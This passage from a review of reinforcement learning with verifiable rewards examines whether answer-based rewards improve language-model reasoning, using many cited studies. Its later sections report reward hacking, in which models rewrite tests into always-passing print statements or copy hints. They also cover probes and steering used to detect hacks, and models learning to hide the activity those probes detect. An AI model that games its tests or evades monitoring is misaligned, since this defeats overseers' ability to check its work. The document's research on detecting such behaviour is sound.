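|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | +1.00 | −0.43 |
| 90% | 85% | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 60% | 70% | −0.15 | +0.06 |

In the last row the assumption fails, and training favours flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when a model has picked up biases or false beliefs in pretraining. They suspect this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

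The theorem also treats all flawed reasoning as one group. A shortcut that gives the right answer 95% of the time earns more reward on average than correct reasoning that succeeds 90% of the time, even if most other flawed reasoning fails. As in Moya and colleagues' analysis, a positive average score doesn't guarantee that correct reasoning becomes more common, because the same weights produce all outputs.

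### Judging the reasoning

To test the theory, Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Another language model checked each solution three times for missing steps and for mistakes in calculation, logic and concepts. The researchers also checked many of these judgments by hand.

Some right answers came from very poor reasoning. One problem asked about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed the rhombus was a square and put the intersection of its diagonals in the wrong place, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

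On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model matched or overtook the trained one given enough attempts, if only one had to reach the right answer. When that attempt also needed correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The difference was smaller on easier benchmarks. These results suggest that the trained model's right answers came with better reasoning, though researchers disagree about whether such results mean that RLVR adds abilities to the base model.

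Wen and colleagues also repeated the training to follow its progress. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time. Its reasoning had improved too, but for a typical one of these problems, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. Answer matching can't correct the reasoning that the judge rejected, because a problem provides no training signal once every sampled answer is correct.

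The judge may have missed errors. As Wen and colleagues point out, the model may also have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no mistakes. But the judge did not affect the reward, so training did not directly encourage the model to fool it.

In another test, the researchers trained new copies of the base model to imitate reasoning from different stages of RLVR. Reasoning from later stages produced better models, even when the researchers used only solutions that the judge had marked as flawed. The flawed solutions had apparently improved in ways that a verdict of correct or incorrect doesn't capture.

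### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Even correct reasoning may have no effect on the answer, since a model can settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test for this by cutting the reasoning short. They keep only the first k tokens (words or parts of words), make the model answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ that it gives its original answer. They define the causal importance of reasoning as

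CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the full reasoning and the sum runs over every cut-off point from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model is just as sure of its answer before the reasoning as after it, CIR is about zero. If it goes from almost ruling out its eventual answer to being sure of it halfway through, CIR is about half its maximum.

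Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the text. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to work it out from what remains, once with the original question and once without. SR is the fraction of cases in which the two answers match. A high score means the reasoning points to an answer by itself, though it may still leave out steps.

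Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance decreased for 19 of them, and sufficiency decreased for 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 for 18 of the 40.

The written reasoning changed in different ways on different tasks. On geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes and equations that led to the answer. On problems that involved rotating, flipping and cropping a grid of numbers, its answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. When Llama 3.2 3B learned a number puzzle called futoshiki, its reasoning ended up as the words "reasoning process here", which come from the prompt template.

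Reasoning can be necessary even when its causal importance is low. If the model works out the answer in the first tenth of the text and spends the rest checking it, the reasoning gets a low score even though the first tenth was essential. Yu and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they trained the same model on the same tasks but made it answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model without reasoning was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the model with reasoning was 18 points more accurate.

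Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points. When accuracy rose by less, sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks. The 50-point threshold applies to one model on these puzzles and isn't general. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, yet causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 also ended with clearer reasoning on more of the puzzles than the 3-billion-weight version.

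### Right answers without the right steps

Reasoning is easier to check on problems where a program can score the whole solution. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used two such problems. In activity scheduling, the model selects as many activities as possible from a timetable without any overlaps. In the longest increasing subsequence problem, it selects as many numbers as possible from a list so that they rise from left to right. From 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the best selection is 335, 452 and 606, so the answer is 3. Every instance had exactly one best selection. The model had to give both the selection and its size, but only the size counted toward the reward.

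The researchers sampled 256 responses to each test problem and took the most common answer. In activity scheduling, training that rewarded the right size raised the accuracy of the size from about 24% to 68%, and the accuracy of the selection from 0.4% to 34%. After training, about half of the answers with the right size still lacked the right selection.

On the subsequence problem, by contrast, the model became better at giving the length of the subsequence, but its selections stayed poor. Within a few updates it stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a short answer. A small bonus for keeping the required format made the responses long again but did not improve the selections.

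Both problems have a small whole number as the answer, so ease of guessing doesn't obviously explain the difference. The procedures may matter more. A model can find the best schedule by repeatedly choosing the earliest-finishing activity that still fits. To find the subsequence, it has to track many partial selections at once, and a clumsy attempt may be no more accurate than a guess. In Wen and colleagues' terms, α and β would then be almost equal for the reasoning the model could produce, though nobody has measured this.

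Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) controlled the reasoning more strictly in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each path, the training text included a log from A*, a standard search algorithm. The log listed the cells A* considered and their estimated costs. A program could replay any log a model wrote and reject it at the first illegal step.

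For one group of models, the researchers swapped the logs between mazes, so that each maze was paired with a log of a search through a different one. On new mazes without loops, models trained on paths alone succeeded 10.0% of the time, those trained on correct logs 79.9%, and those trained on swapped logs 83.3%. The logs helped, but not by showing the model how to search the maze it was given. As the researchers increased the share of swapped logs, accuracy fell and then recovered. They concluded that the consistency of the logs matters more than their correctness.

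The researchers then trained these models further with rewards for correct paths. The table shows results on new mazes of the type each model had trained on.

| Mazes | Logs in original training | Correct paths, before and after | Valid logs among correct paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | correct | 79.9%, 89.6% | 97.1%, 98.2% |
| Without loops | swapped | 83.3%, 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
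| Cave-like | correct | 56.2%, 89.1% | 81.1%, 43.4% |
| Cave-like | swapped | 89.1%, 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

In the third row, solutions with both a correct path and a valid log fell from 46% of all outputs to 39%, while the reward rose by 33 points. If the valid log is part of the intended task, this is the pattern Moya and colleagues describe, in which the reward rises while correctness falls. The validity test is strict, since one illegal step invalidates a log that may be thousands of tokens long, but the reward for correct paths still did not help preserve valid logs.

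### Gains from random rewards

Better answers and different reasoning after RLVR may not come from the information in the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on 500 problems from the MATH collection. Its accuracy before this training was 49.4%.

| Rewarded outputs | Gain in percentage points |
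|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all outputs | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which outputs are good. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can push a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, for example, the rule blocks a token with a probability of 85% from falling below 68%, but it never blocks an increase, because the upper limit would be 102%. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, so blocking only decreases leaves a net push upward, which strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

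Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions before training and in over 90% afterwards, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, solutions with code were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the others. The increase in code use can explain only part of the 21.4-point gain in overall accuracy. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every solution would have raised overall accuracy to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. At least 9.9 points must therefore have come from improvements within the two groups.

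Other researchers explain the gains differently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

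The starting model matters under any of these explanations. Random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of a model on the same outputs with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other.

Comparing a model's reasoning before and after RLVR therefore doesn't show that the reward improved it. A comparison with random rewards would make Wen and colleagues' case stronger. However, their largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Shao and colleagues found that weak and random rewards changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points and true rewards were clearly better. This makes it less likely that Wen and colleagues' gains came only from strengthening behaviors the model already had.

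### Teaching and rewarding the steps

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to make the reasoning more useful. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both of their measures had ended near zero. Before RLVR, they trained the model to imitate a few worked solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed.

| Worked solutions | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
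|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of worked solutions. Useful reasoning was therefore possible on these tasks and would have earned more reward, but RLVR alone had not produced it.

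The other remedy needed no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for right answers. Increasing one usually increased the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also measured sufficiency with such restatements removed, and that score rose too. An output verifier alone can't compute the reward for causal importance, because it uses the model's answer probabilities at ten points in the reasoning.

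Rewarding more of the solution also helped Alam and Rastogi's models. When the reward required the exact selection instead of its size, selection accuracy rose from 34% to 72% in activity scheduling and from about 8% to 42% in the subsequence problem.

The usual method for activity scheduling begins by sorting the activities by finishing time, and the trained models often started with what looked like a sorted list. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only a correct sorted list, the model wrote the list without choosing a valid schedule, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Combining this reward with those for the answer and the selection did no better than rewarding the selection alone.

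The sorted list may never have been important. Even the models trained to produce the exact selection sorted the activities correctly in only about 2% of cases, far less often than they found the best schedule. So they must usually have found the best schedule without a correct sorted list, although their text suggested that sorting was the first step.

### When a task makes reasoning necessary

Rewarding right answers improves reasoning when the reasoning helps the model reach them. On many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles, the 3-billion-weight model did just as well by answering directly, so better reasoning earned no extra reward, and the reasoning could become vague or empty without lowering the reward. On the hardest MATH problems, and probably on the competition problems that Wen and colleagues used, direct answers fail more often and the gap between α and β is wider.

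The network's depth is one reason a task might require written steps. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. For example, a seven-layer model using Li and colleagues' associative algorithm can combine at most 128 shuffles, so it can't track 1,000 in a single pass. If it writes down the order of the objects after every 100 shuffles, each part is short enough for one pass.

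Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning therefore depends on the model as well as the task. A deeper network might track all 1,000 shuffles without writing anything, and a network that has memorised the answer to a competition problem can give it without solving the problem.

The model also has to produce useful reasoning before a reward can strengthen it. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, tasks that started with higher causal importance tended to end with it too (rank correlation 0.40), and the same was true of sufficiency (0.62). The worked solutions from o3-mini probably helped because they gave the model a kind of reasoning it had rarely produced by itself. The task and the verifier were the same with and without these solutions, so the starting model influenced whether the reasoning became useful.

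None of this requires the reasoning to be valid for the problem being solved. The maze models trained on swapped logs did much better than models trained without logs, even though the logs they wrote were never valid for the maze they were solving.

### Readable steps and the network's own steps

Suppose a model's written reasoning is correct and its answer depends on it. To multiply 17 by 24, the model writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds the two products to get 408. If an experimenter changes the 68 to 69 and the answer becomes 409, the model is evidently using the number it wrote. The text then describes the algorithm correctly at this level of detail.

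But the text doesn't show how the network found 340. One network might have retrieved the product from memory, while another multiplied 17 by 2 and appended a zero. They could also add 340 and 68 differently, as networks that learned modular addition may combine their inputs in different ways. Both networks would write the same text and earn the same reward, even from a verifier that checked every line.

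*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens' role in the computation from their meaning in English. The network starts a new round of computation for each token, and the tokens already written carry the state from one round to the next. A model might use them in a way that doesn't match their English meaning, as a person might move a paperweight to remember where they stopped counting.

*Position* (2025) warns against treating these tokens as a record of thought, and adds that some commercial models show users only a summary of them. Those users have even less evidence about the computation. Removing or changing the original tokens can show whether the answer depends on them, but finding out how the network uses a token such as "340" requires examining activity inside the network.

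## What output rewards change inside trained models

RLVR starts from a base model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, so the trained model may have inherited most of its algorithms and representations from the base model. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, so it inherited none. Comparing the two helps separate the effects of the reward from those of the starting weights.

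### Problems the base model can already solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they sampled n outputs for each problem, counted the c correct ones and calculated

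pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen outputs are all wrong. If 2 of 256 outputs are correct, pass@1 is 0.8%, but pass@128 is 75%.

The table follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on competition mathematics.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
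|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's success rate on a single attempt at a new problem nearly tripled, but the share of new problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. Yue and colleagues saw the same general pattern in other models, and on programming problems and problems with images. One base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

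With so many attempts, a model may reach some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Excluding one unclear case, they found at least one correct chain of thought for five of six problems. This only partly answers the objection, because Wen and colleagues found that the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME when the reasoning also had to be correct.

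Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model, averaged over the text's tokens. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. But they tested only two problems, and an average over hundreds of tokens can hide a few steps that the base model would almost never take.

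These measurements suggest that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, as Zhang found for existing errors in code. But they all concern outputs, so they don't show that the trained model computes those solutions in the same way as before.

Training on solutions written by a stronger model extended what a model could solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined this training with RLVR. Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Three rounds of the combined training, each starting with a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved, raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. With RLVR alone, a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, but the teacher's solutions supplied reasoning that the reward could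 then strengthen.

### New abilities from old skills

A model that makes fewer mistakes at each step can solve longer problems without learning a new kind of step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that this is how RLVR produces new abilities. If a problem needs five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

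They tested this with four artificial algebraic systems. In one of them, the model combined movements along a line, such as 3 forward and 33 back, with the distances written in a letter code. Training used only single operations, while the test problems chained two to five. The base models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those problems at least 12.5% of the time, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

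Wang and colleagues call this a new ability because they define inability as a success rate below about 2.3%, the highest rate reasonably compatible with 128 failures in 128 attempts. This threshold depends on the number of attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. So Wang and colleagues may agree with Yue and colleagues about what training does and disagree mainly about what to call it.

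Success on whole problems correlated strongly with the product of the success rates for the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. This fits a model that uses its old procedure more reliably, although a new procedure that also works step by step could give the same correlation. Llama and Gemma models also lost accuracy on some operations they had previously done well, while the average reward rose.

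Combining skills may be a separate skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations it already knows. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When earlier training had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. When it had included none, reinforcement learning on the same long chains brought no improvement, although the model could solve the separate parts.

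Other experiments also suggest that practice at combining matters:

- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often exceeded 69% accuracy on each but mostly failed problems that needed both.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part problems gave a model with 4 billion weights 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems.
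- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills was less helpful for combined tasks.

Wang and colleagues' models may have succeeded without such practice because the test problems only repeated one familiar kind of operation, and the base models could probably already work through a chain of steps.

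In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each solution to Countdown, the number puzzle in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, as a tree of operations. Trained models could produce tree shapes they had not seen in training, so they weren't just repeating memorised patterns. They learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak at expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). The verifier rewards every correct expression equally, so this order probably comes from how the model builds expressions, but an expression's shape doesn't reveal how the network found it.

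### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared weights before and after training across ten models and seven training methods, some of which use human preferences instead of a verifier. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with verifiable rewards alone, 86% stayed the same. Supervised training, in which a model imitates given texts, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

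The changed weights were spread fairly evenly through almost all the layers. The changes had nearly full rank, so no small set of directions could account for them. Repeating the training with all the other weights frozen produced an almost identical model.

When two runs used different random seeds, one changed about 60% of the weights that the other changed, compared with 37% expected by chance. The starting model therefore seems to influence which weights training changes. Mukherjee and colleagues think so few weights change mainly because the model learns from outputs close to those it already produces, so it needs only small adjustments.

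Rounding may explain part of the result. The models store their weights in a format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.1, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.0005 apart, so a smaller change can disappear when the developers save the model. Some weights that look unchanged may have changed slightly during training.

Even an exact count of changed weights wouldn't show how much the algorithm changed. The matrix Q from the earlier section can alter every weight in a two-layer linear network without changing any output. But in the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth. A few changed weights could switch a language model from one method it already has to another.

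*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the direction of the weight changes instead of their number. It measures the main direction of change in each part of the network at step 20 and again at step 80. In a run without reward hacking, the similarity between the two directions was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a run with hacking, it was about 0.2 lower on average, and below 0.1 in some layers. Hacking might require a different kind of change from honest learning, but switching between two honest methods might also lower the similarity, so the measurement can't identify what the model switched to.

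### Concepts that keep their directions

A network often represents a concept as a direction in its activity, so moving the activity along that direction strengthens the concept. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning changes these directions for three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator, and knowing that an evaluator will check the output.

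For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the concept was present. They found its direction by averaging the difference in activity over 60 of the pairs:

d = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activity for the sentence with the concept, hᵢ⁻ is the activity for the one without it, and N is 60. The direction correctly distinguished the sentences in all 20 remaining pairs.

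Wu and Tang trained each of two small models twice on programming problems, once with protected tests and once with permission to rewrite the function that ran the tests. The models with permission learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed. Wu and Tang then found the three directions again in each trained model and compared them with the original ones. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was at least 0.99 in every case, which means the angle between them was at most about eight degrees.

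The models therefore inherited these representations from earlier training. But the directions were equally stable in the models that learned to cheat and those that didn't, so both groups could represent a shortcut in the same way and still differ in how often they took one. Wu and Tang also found the directions using sentences unrelated to programming, so the features a model uses to trace a loop or choose a data structure might have changed without affecting these directions.

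Problem difficulty influenced which rewarded behaviour the models learned. On harder problems, both models first tried to rewrite the tests but failed, because their own programs couldn't pass the new tests. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, succeeded too rarely, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements. This happened with all five random seeds for both models. On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, although the loophole was still open.

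### A network with nothing to inherit

AlphaZero's training avoids the problem of inherited representations. Its network receives a chess position and returns a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. Training then minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

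where z is the result of the game, v is the predicted result, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and π(a) is the share of the search devoted to that move. The result z acts as a verifier, since it depends only on the moves and the rules. Nobody gave AlphaZero human games to imitate or told it which features of a position matter.

McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network. They trained linear probes to predict concepts such as material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility and king safety from AlphaZero's activity at different layers and stages of training. Many of these concepts came from Stockfish, a chess program that relied on rules written by people. The probes became accurate for many of the concepts as AlphaZero learned to play, and material became important earlier than subtler concepts.

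This is better evidence for the influence of the task than similarities between two language models would be, because the language models may have learned from the same text. In chess, a player with an extra queen usually wins, so any network that has to predict results would benefit from representing material.

Researchers can only probe for concepts they already have in mind. A probe may also compute a concept itself instead of reading it from the network. The input to AlphaZero's network marks where each type of piece stands, so a linear probe could calculate material by counting pieces, even from an untrained network. A rise in a probe's accuracy during training is therefore better evidence that the network has learned a concept than high accuracy at the end. Even if accuracy rises, the network might contain the concept without using it to choose moves.

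AlphaZero's search and architecture also influenced what its network learned. Search supplied a detailed target for every move, in addition to the single result of each game. A network that had to play without search might need to calculate more of the continuations internally. AlphaZero's network was also convolutional, so it applied the same local calculations across the board and could easily detect local patterns of pieces. To separate these influences from the effect of chess itself, researchers would have to train other architectures, with and without search, and look for the same concepts.

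Different training runs of AlphaZero learned to play differently. McGrath and colleagues report that after the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, some trained versions preferred to move a pawn and others a knight. Both replies are sound, so the choice made little difference to the results of the games, and random differences between the runs determined which move each version preferred.

Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without naming them in advance. They compared the network's activity along lines of play that the search preferred with its activity along worse ones, and found directions that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it met two conditions:

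- An earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from example positions.
- The concept fitted the activity from AlphaZero's own games better than the activity from human games.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions. This suggests the directions contain real chess knowledge. However, four players are too few to measure the benefit precisely, and practice alone may have helped.

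The method partly answers the objection that probes find only what researchers look for, although it still assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. It also shows that AlphaZero's knowledge only partly overlaps with that of human players. Every strong chess player may come to represent material, while other concepts may depend on how the player learns and how far ahead it can search.

Yue and colleagues discuss why RLVR doesn't work like AlphaZero. A language model can write far more token sequences than a game has legal moves, and if it started from random weights, almost none of its outputs would earn a reward. Pretraining makes useful outputs common enough to reward, but it also keeps training close to what the base model already does. An AlphaZero-style experiment, which would train a language model with the same verifier but no pretraining, is therefore impractical.

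### Using activity to detect hacks

If honest solutions and hacks involve different internal activity, a probe might detect hacks that are not visible in the outputs. Wu and Tang used ordinary sentences, without labelled examples of hacking, to find a "shortcut direction" in the model's internal activity. They then measured how far the activity during each attempt extended along that direction. The hack scored higher in 97% of random pairs of one hack and one non-hack. Control directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance, at between 51% and 57%.

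But anyone who read these programs could see that they had replaced the tests. A small arithmetic experiment in 2026 had the same limitation, that the cheating was visible in the output. Its checker accepted either the correct answer or a certain wrong answer, which appeared in the prompt as a hint, and the model learned to copy the hint. A probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly, but comparing each answer with the hint did so perfectly. Before the model started writing, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe did little better than chance. In another version, the checker required several lines of working. The model could have disguised its copying with false calculations, but it learned to do the arithmetic instead. The experiment used one very small model with one run per version, so larger models might well learn the disguised hack.

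*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, on long programming tasks. The tests for these tasks are deliberately wrong, so the model can pass them only by cheating. Of 103 attempts, 42 ended in a successful hack. Another language model labelled the sentences in which Qwen planned a hack and those in which it refused to.

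The researchers first compared sentences about hacking, and sentences about refusing, with the rest of the reasoning. The resulting two directions were partly alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.35. Both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model acts, so a simple hacking probe might partly detect that the model has reached a decision. Subtracting one direction from the other removes what they share. Activity along the new direction often fluctuated sharply shortly before a hack, which suggests that a monitor should track brief peaks as well as the average.

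Meek and colleagues also used this direction to change the model's behaviour. Whenever the activity h extended too far along the direction v, they reduced it to a fixed limit τ:

h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v

Here p is how far h extends along v. If the limit is 3 and p is 5, the rule reduces p by 2, and if p is 2, it changes nothing. They report that interventions of this kind significantly reduced hacking with little loss of the model's abilities, and that intervening on directions found in programming tasks also reduced hacking in other tasks. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the activity changed what the model did, but it doesn't show the steps that lead to a hack. Written instructions against hacking also worked well.

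The experiment doesn't show that a model's internal activity separates hacks from honest work better than its outputs do. On these tasks, a passed test already proves that the model cheated, and the probe's labels came from the model's written reasoning. The probe's advantage would be an earlier warning, or a warning about a model that doesn't write down its plans.

The models that collapsed into bluffing on Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles are a clearer case of internal activity containing information that the outputs don't. But the researchers had labels to train their probe only because a program had solved every puzzle. They would have had no labels for a task where nobody can tell a hack from an honest solution.

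Using a probe during training could also make the probe less reliable. Once the probe's score affects the reward, a model can increase its reward either by hacking less or by hacking in a way that produces a lower score. Meek and colleagues avoid training against their probes because capable models can learn to hide the activity that a probe detects. Wu and Tang did reduce the reward for attempts that scored high on the shortcut direction, and report that this suppressed hacking more robustly than changing the model's activity while it wrote.

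## Comparisons of representations across large models

Researchers can compare large models by measuring whether they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues used such measurements to argue that separately trained networks are developing increasingly similar representations, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They think this happens because the models all learn from the same reality. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach and its caption record the same scene, so a vision model and a language model could learn similar things from them.

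"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. It also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations tended to match those of vision models.

### Three possible causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this convergence. The first is the contravariance principle, applied to many tasks at once. Each task rules out some representations, so few remain for models that can do many tasks. The second is that larger models have more capacity. If there is a best representation, a small model may be unable to produce it, while large models of different designs can all get close to it. The third is that networks tend toward simple solutions, and this tendency gets stronger as they grow.

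In the argument from many tasks, representations converge because of the task, while in the argument from simplicity they converge because of inductive bias. Greater capacity could help or hinder convergence, because a larger model also has room for more unusual solutions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models can give the same outputs on the training data and still have different representations, and they rely on the simplicity bias to prevent this. So even in their account, the task doesn't always determine the representation. Valle Pérez and colleagues' evidence for a simplicity bias, however, concerns functions, not representations.

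They also give a mathematical argument for contrastive learning, which trains a model to distinguish things that occur together from things paired at random. This training pushes the similarity between a and b, apart from a constant, toward

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If cups and saucers appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity should be log 8, or about 2.1. If every event corresponded to exactly one image and one caption, these values would be the same for images and text, and both kinds of model would learn the same similarities.

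Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, and no image clearly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a preliminary test, more detailed captions made the language and vision models' representations more similar. The argument also depends on a training objective that specifies how similar each pair should be, and a verifier that only accepts or rejects outputs doesn't provide that information.

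### How to measure similarity

Suppose two models each represent six items as positions on a line.

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 10 |
| kitten | 1 | 11 |
| car | 10 | 0 |
| van | 11 | 1 |
| oak | 20 | 20 |
| pine | 21 | 21 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of items' k nearest neighbours that match between two models. With k = 1, every item has the same nearest neighbour in models A and B, such as "kitten" for "cat", so the overlap is 1. With k = 2, the neighbours of "cat" are "kitten" and "car" in model A, but "kitten" and "van" in model B. Every other item also has one match out of two, so the overlap is 0.5.

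Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement of items. For each model, it builds a table of the similarity between every pair of items, measured relative to the average item, and then calculates how closely the two tables match. A score of 1 means that the tables are identical except for scale. Rotating a representation doesn't change the score. In this example, CKA is only about 0.25, because the animals are closer to the trees in one model and the vehicles are closer in the other.

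Huh and colleagues mostly compared representations by nearest-neighbour overlap. Their scores for language and vision models reached only 0.16 with k = 10, so the models shared fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours on average. Unrelated representations of about 1,000 items would score about 0.01. The overlap was therefore far above chance, but most neighbours still differed. The researchers leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or something important.

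### Correcting for the size of the models

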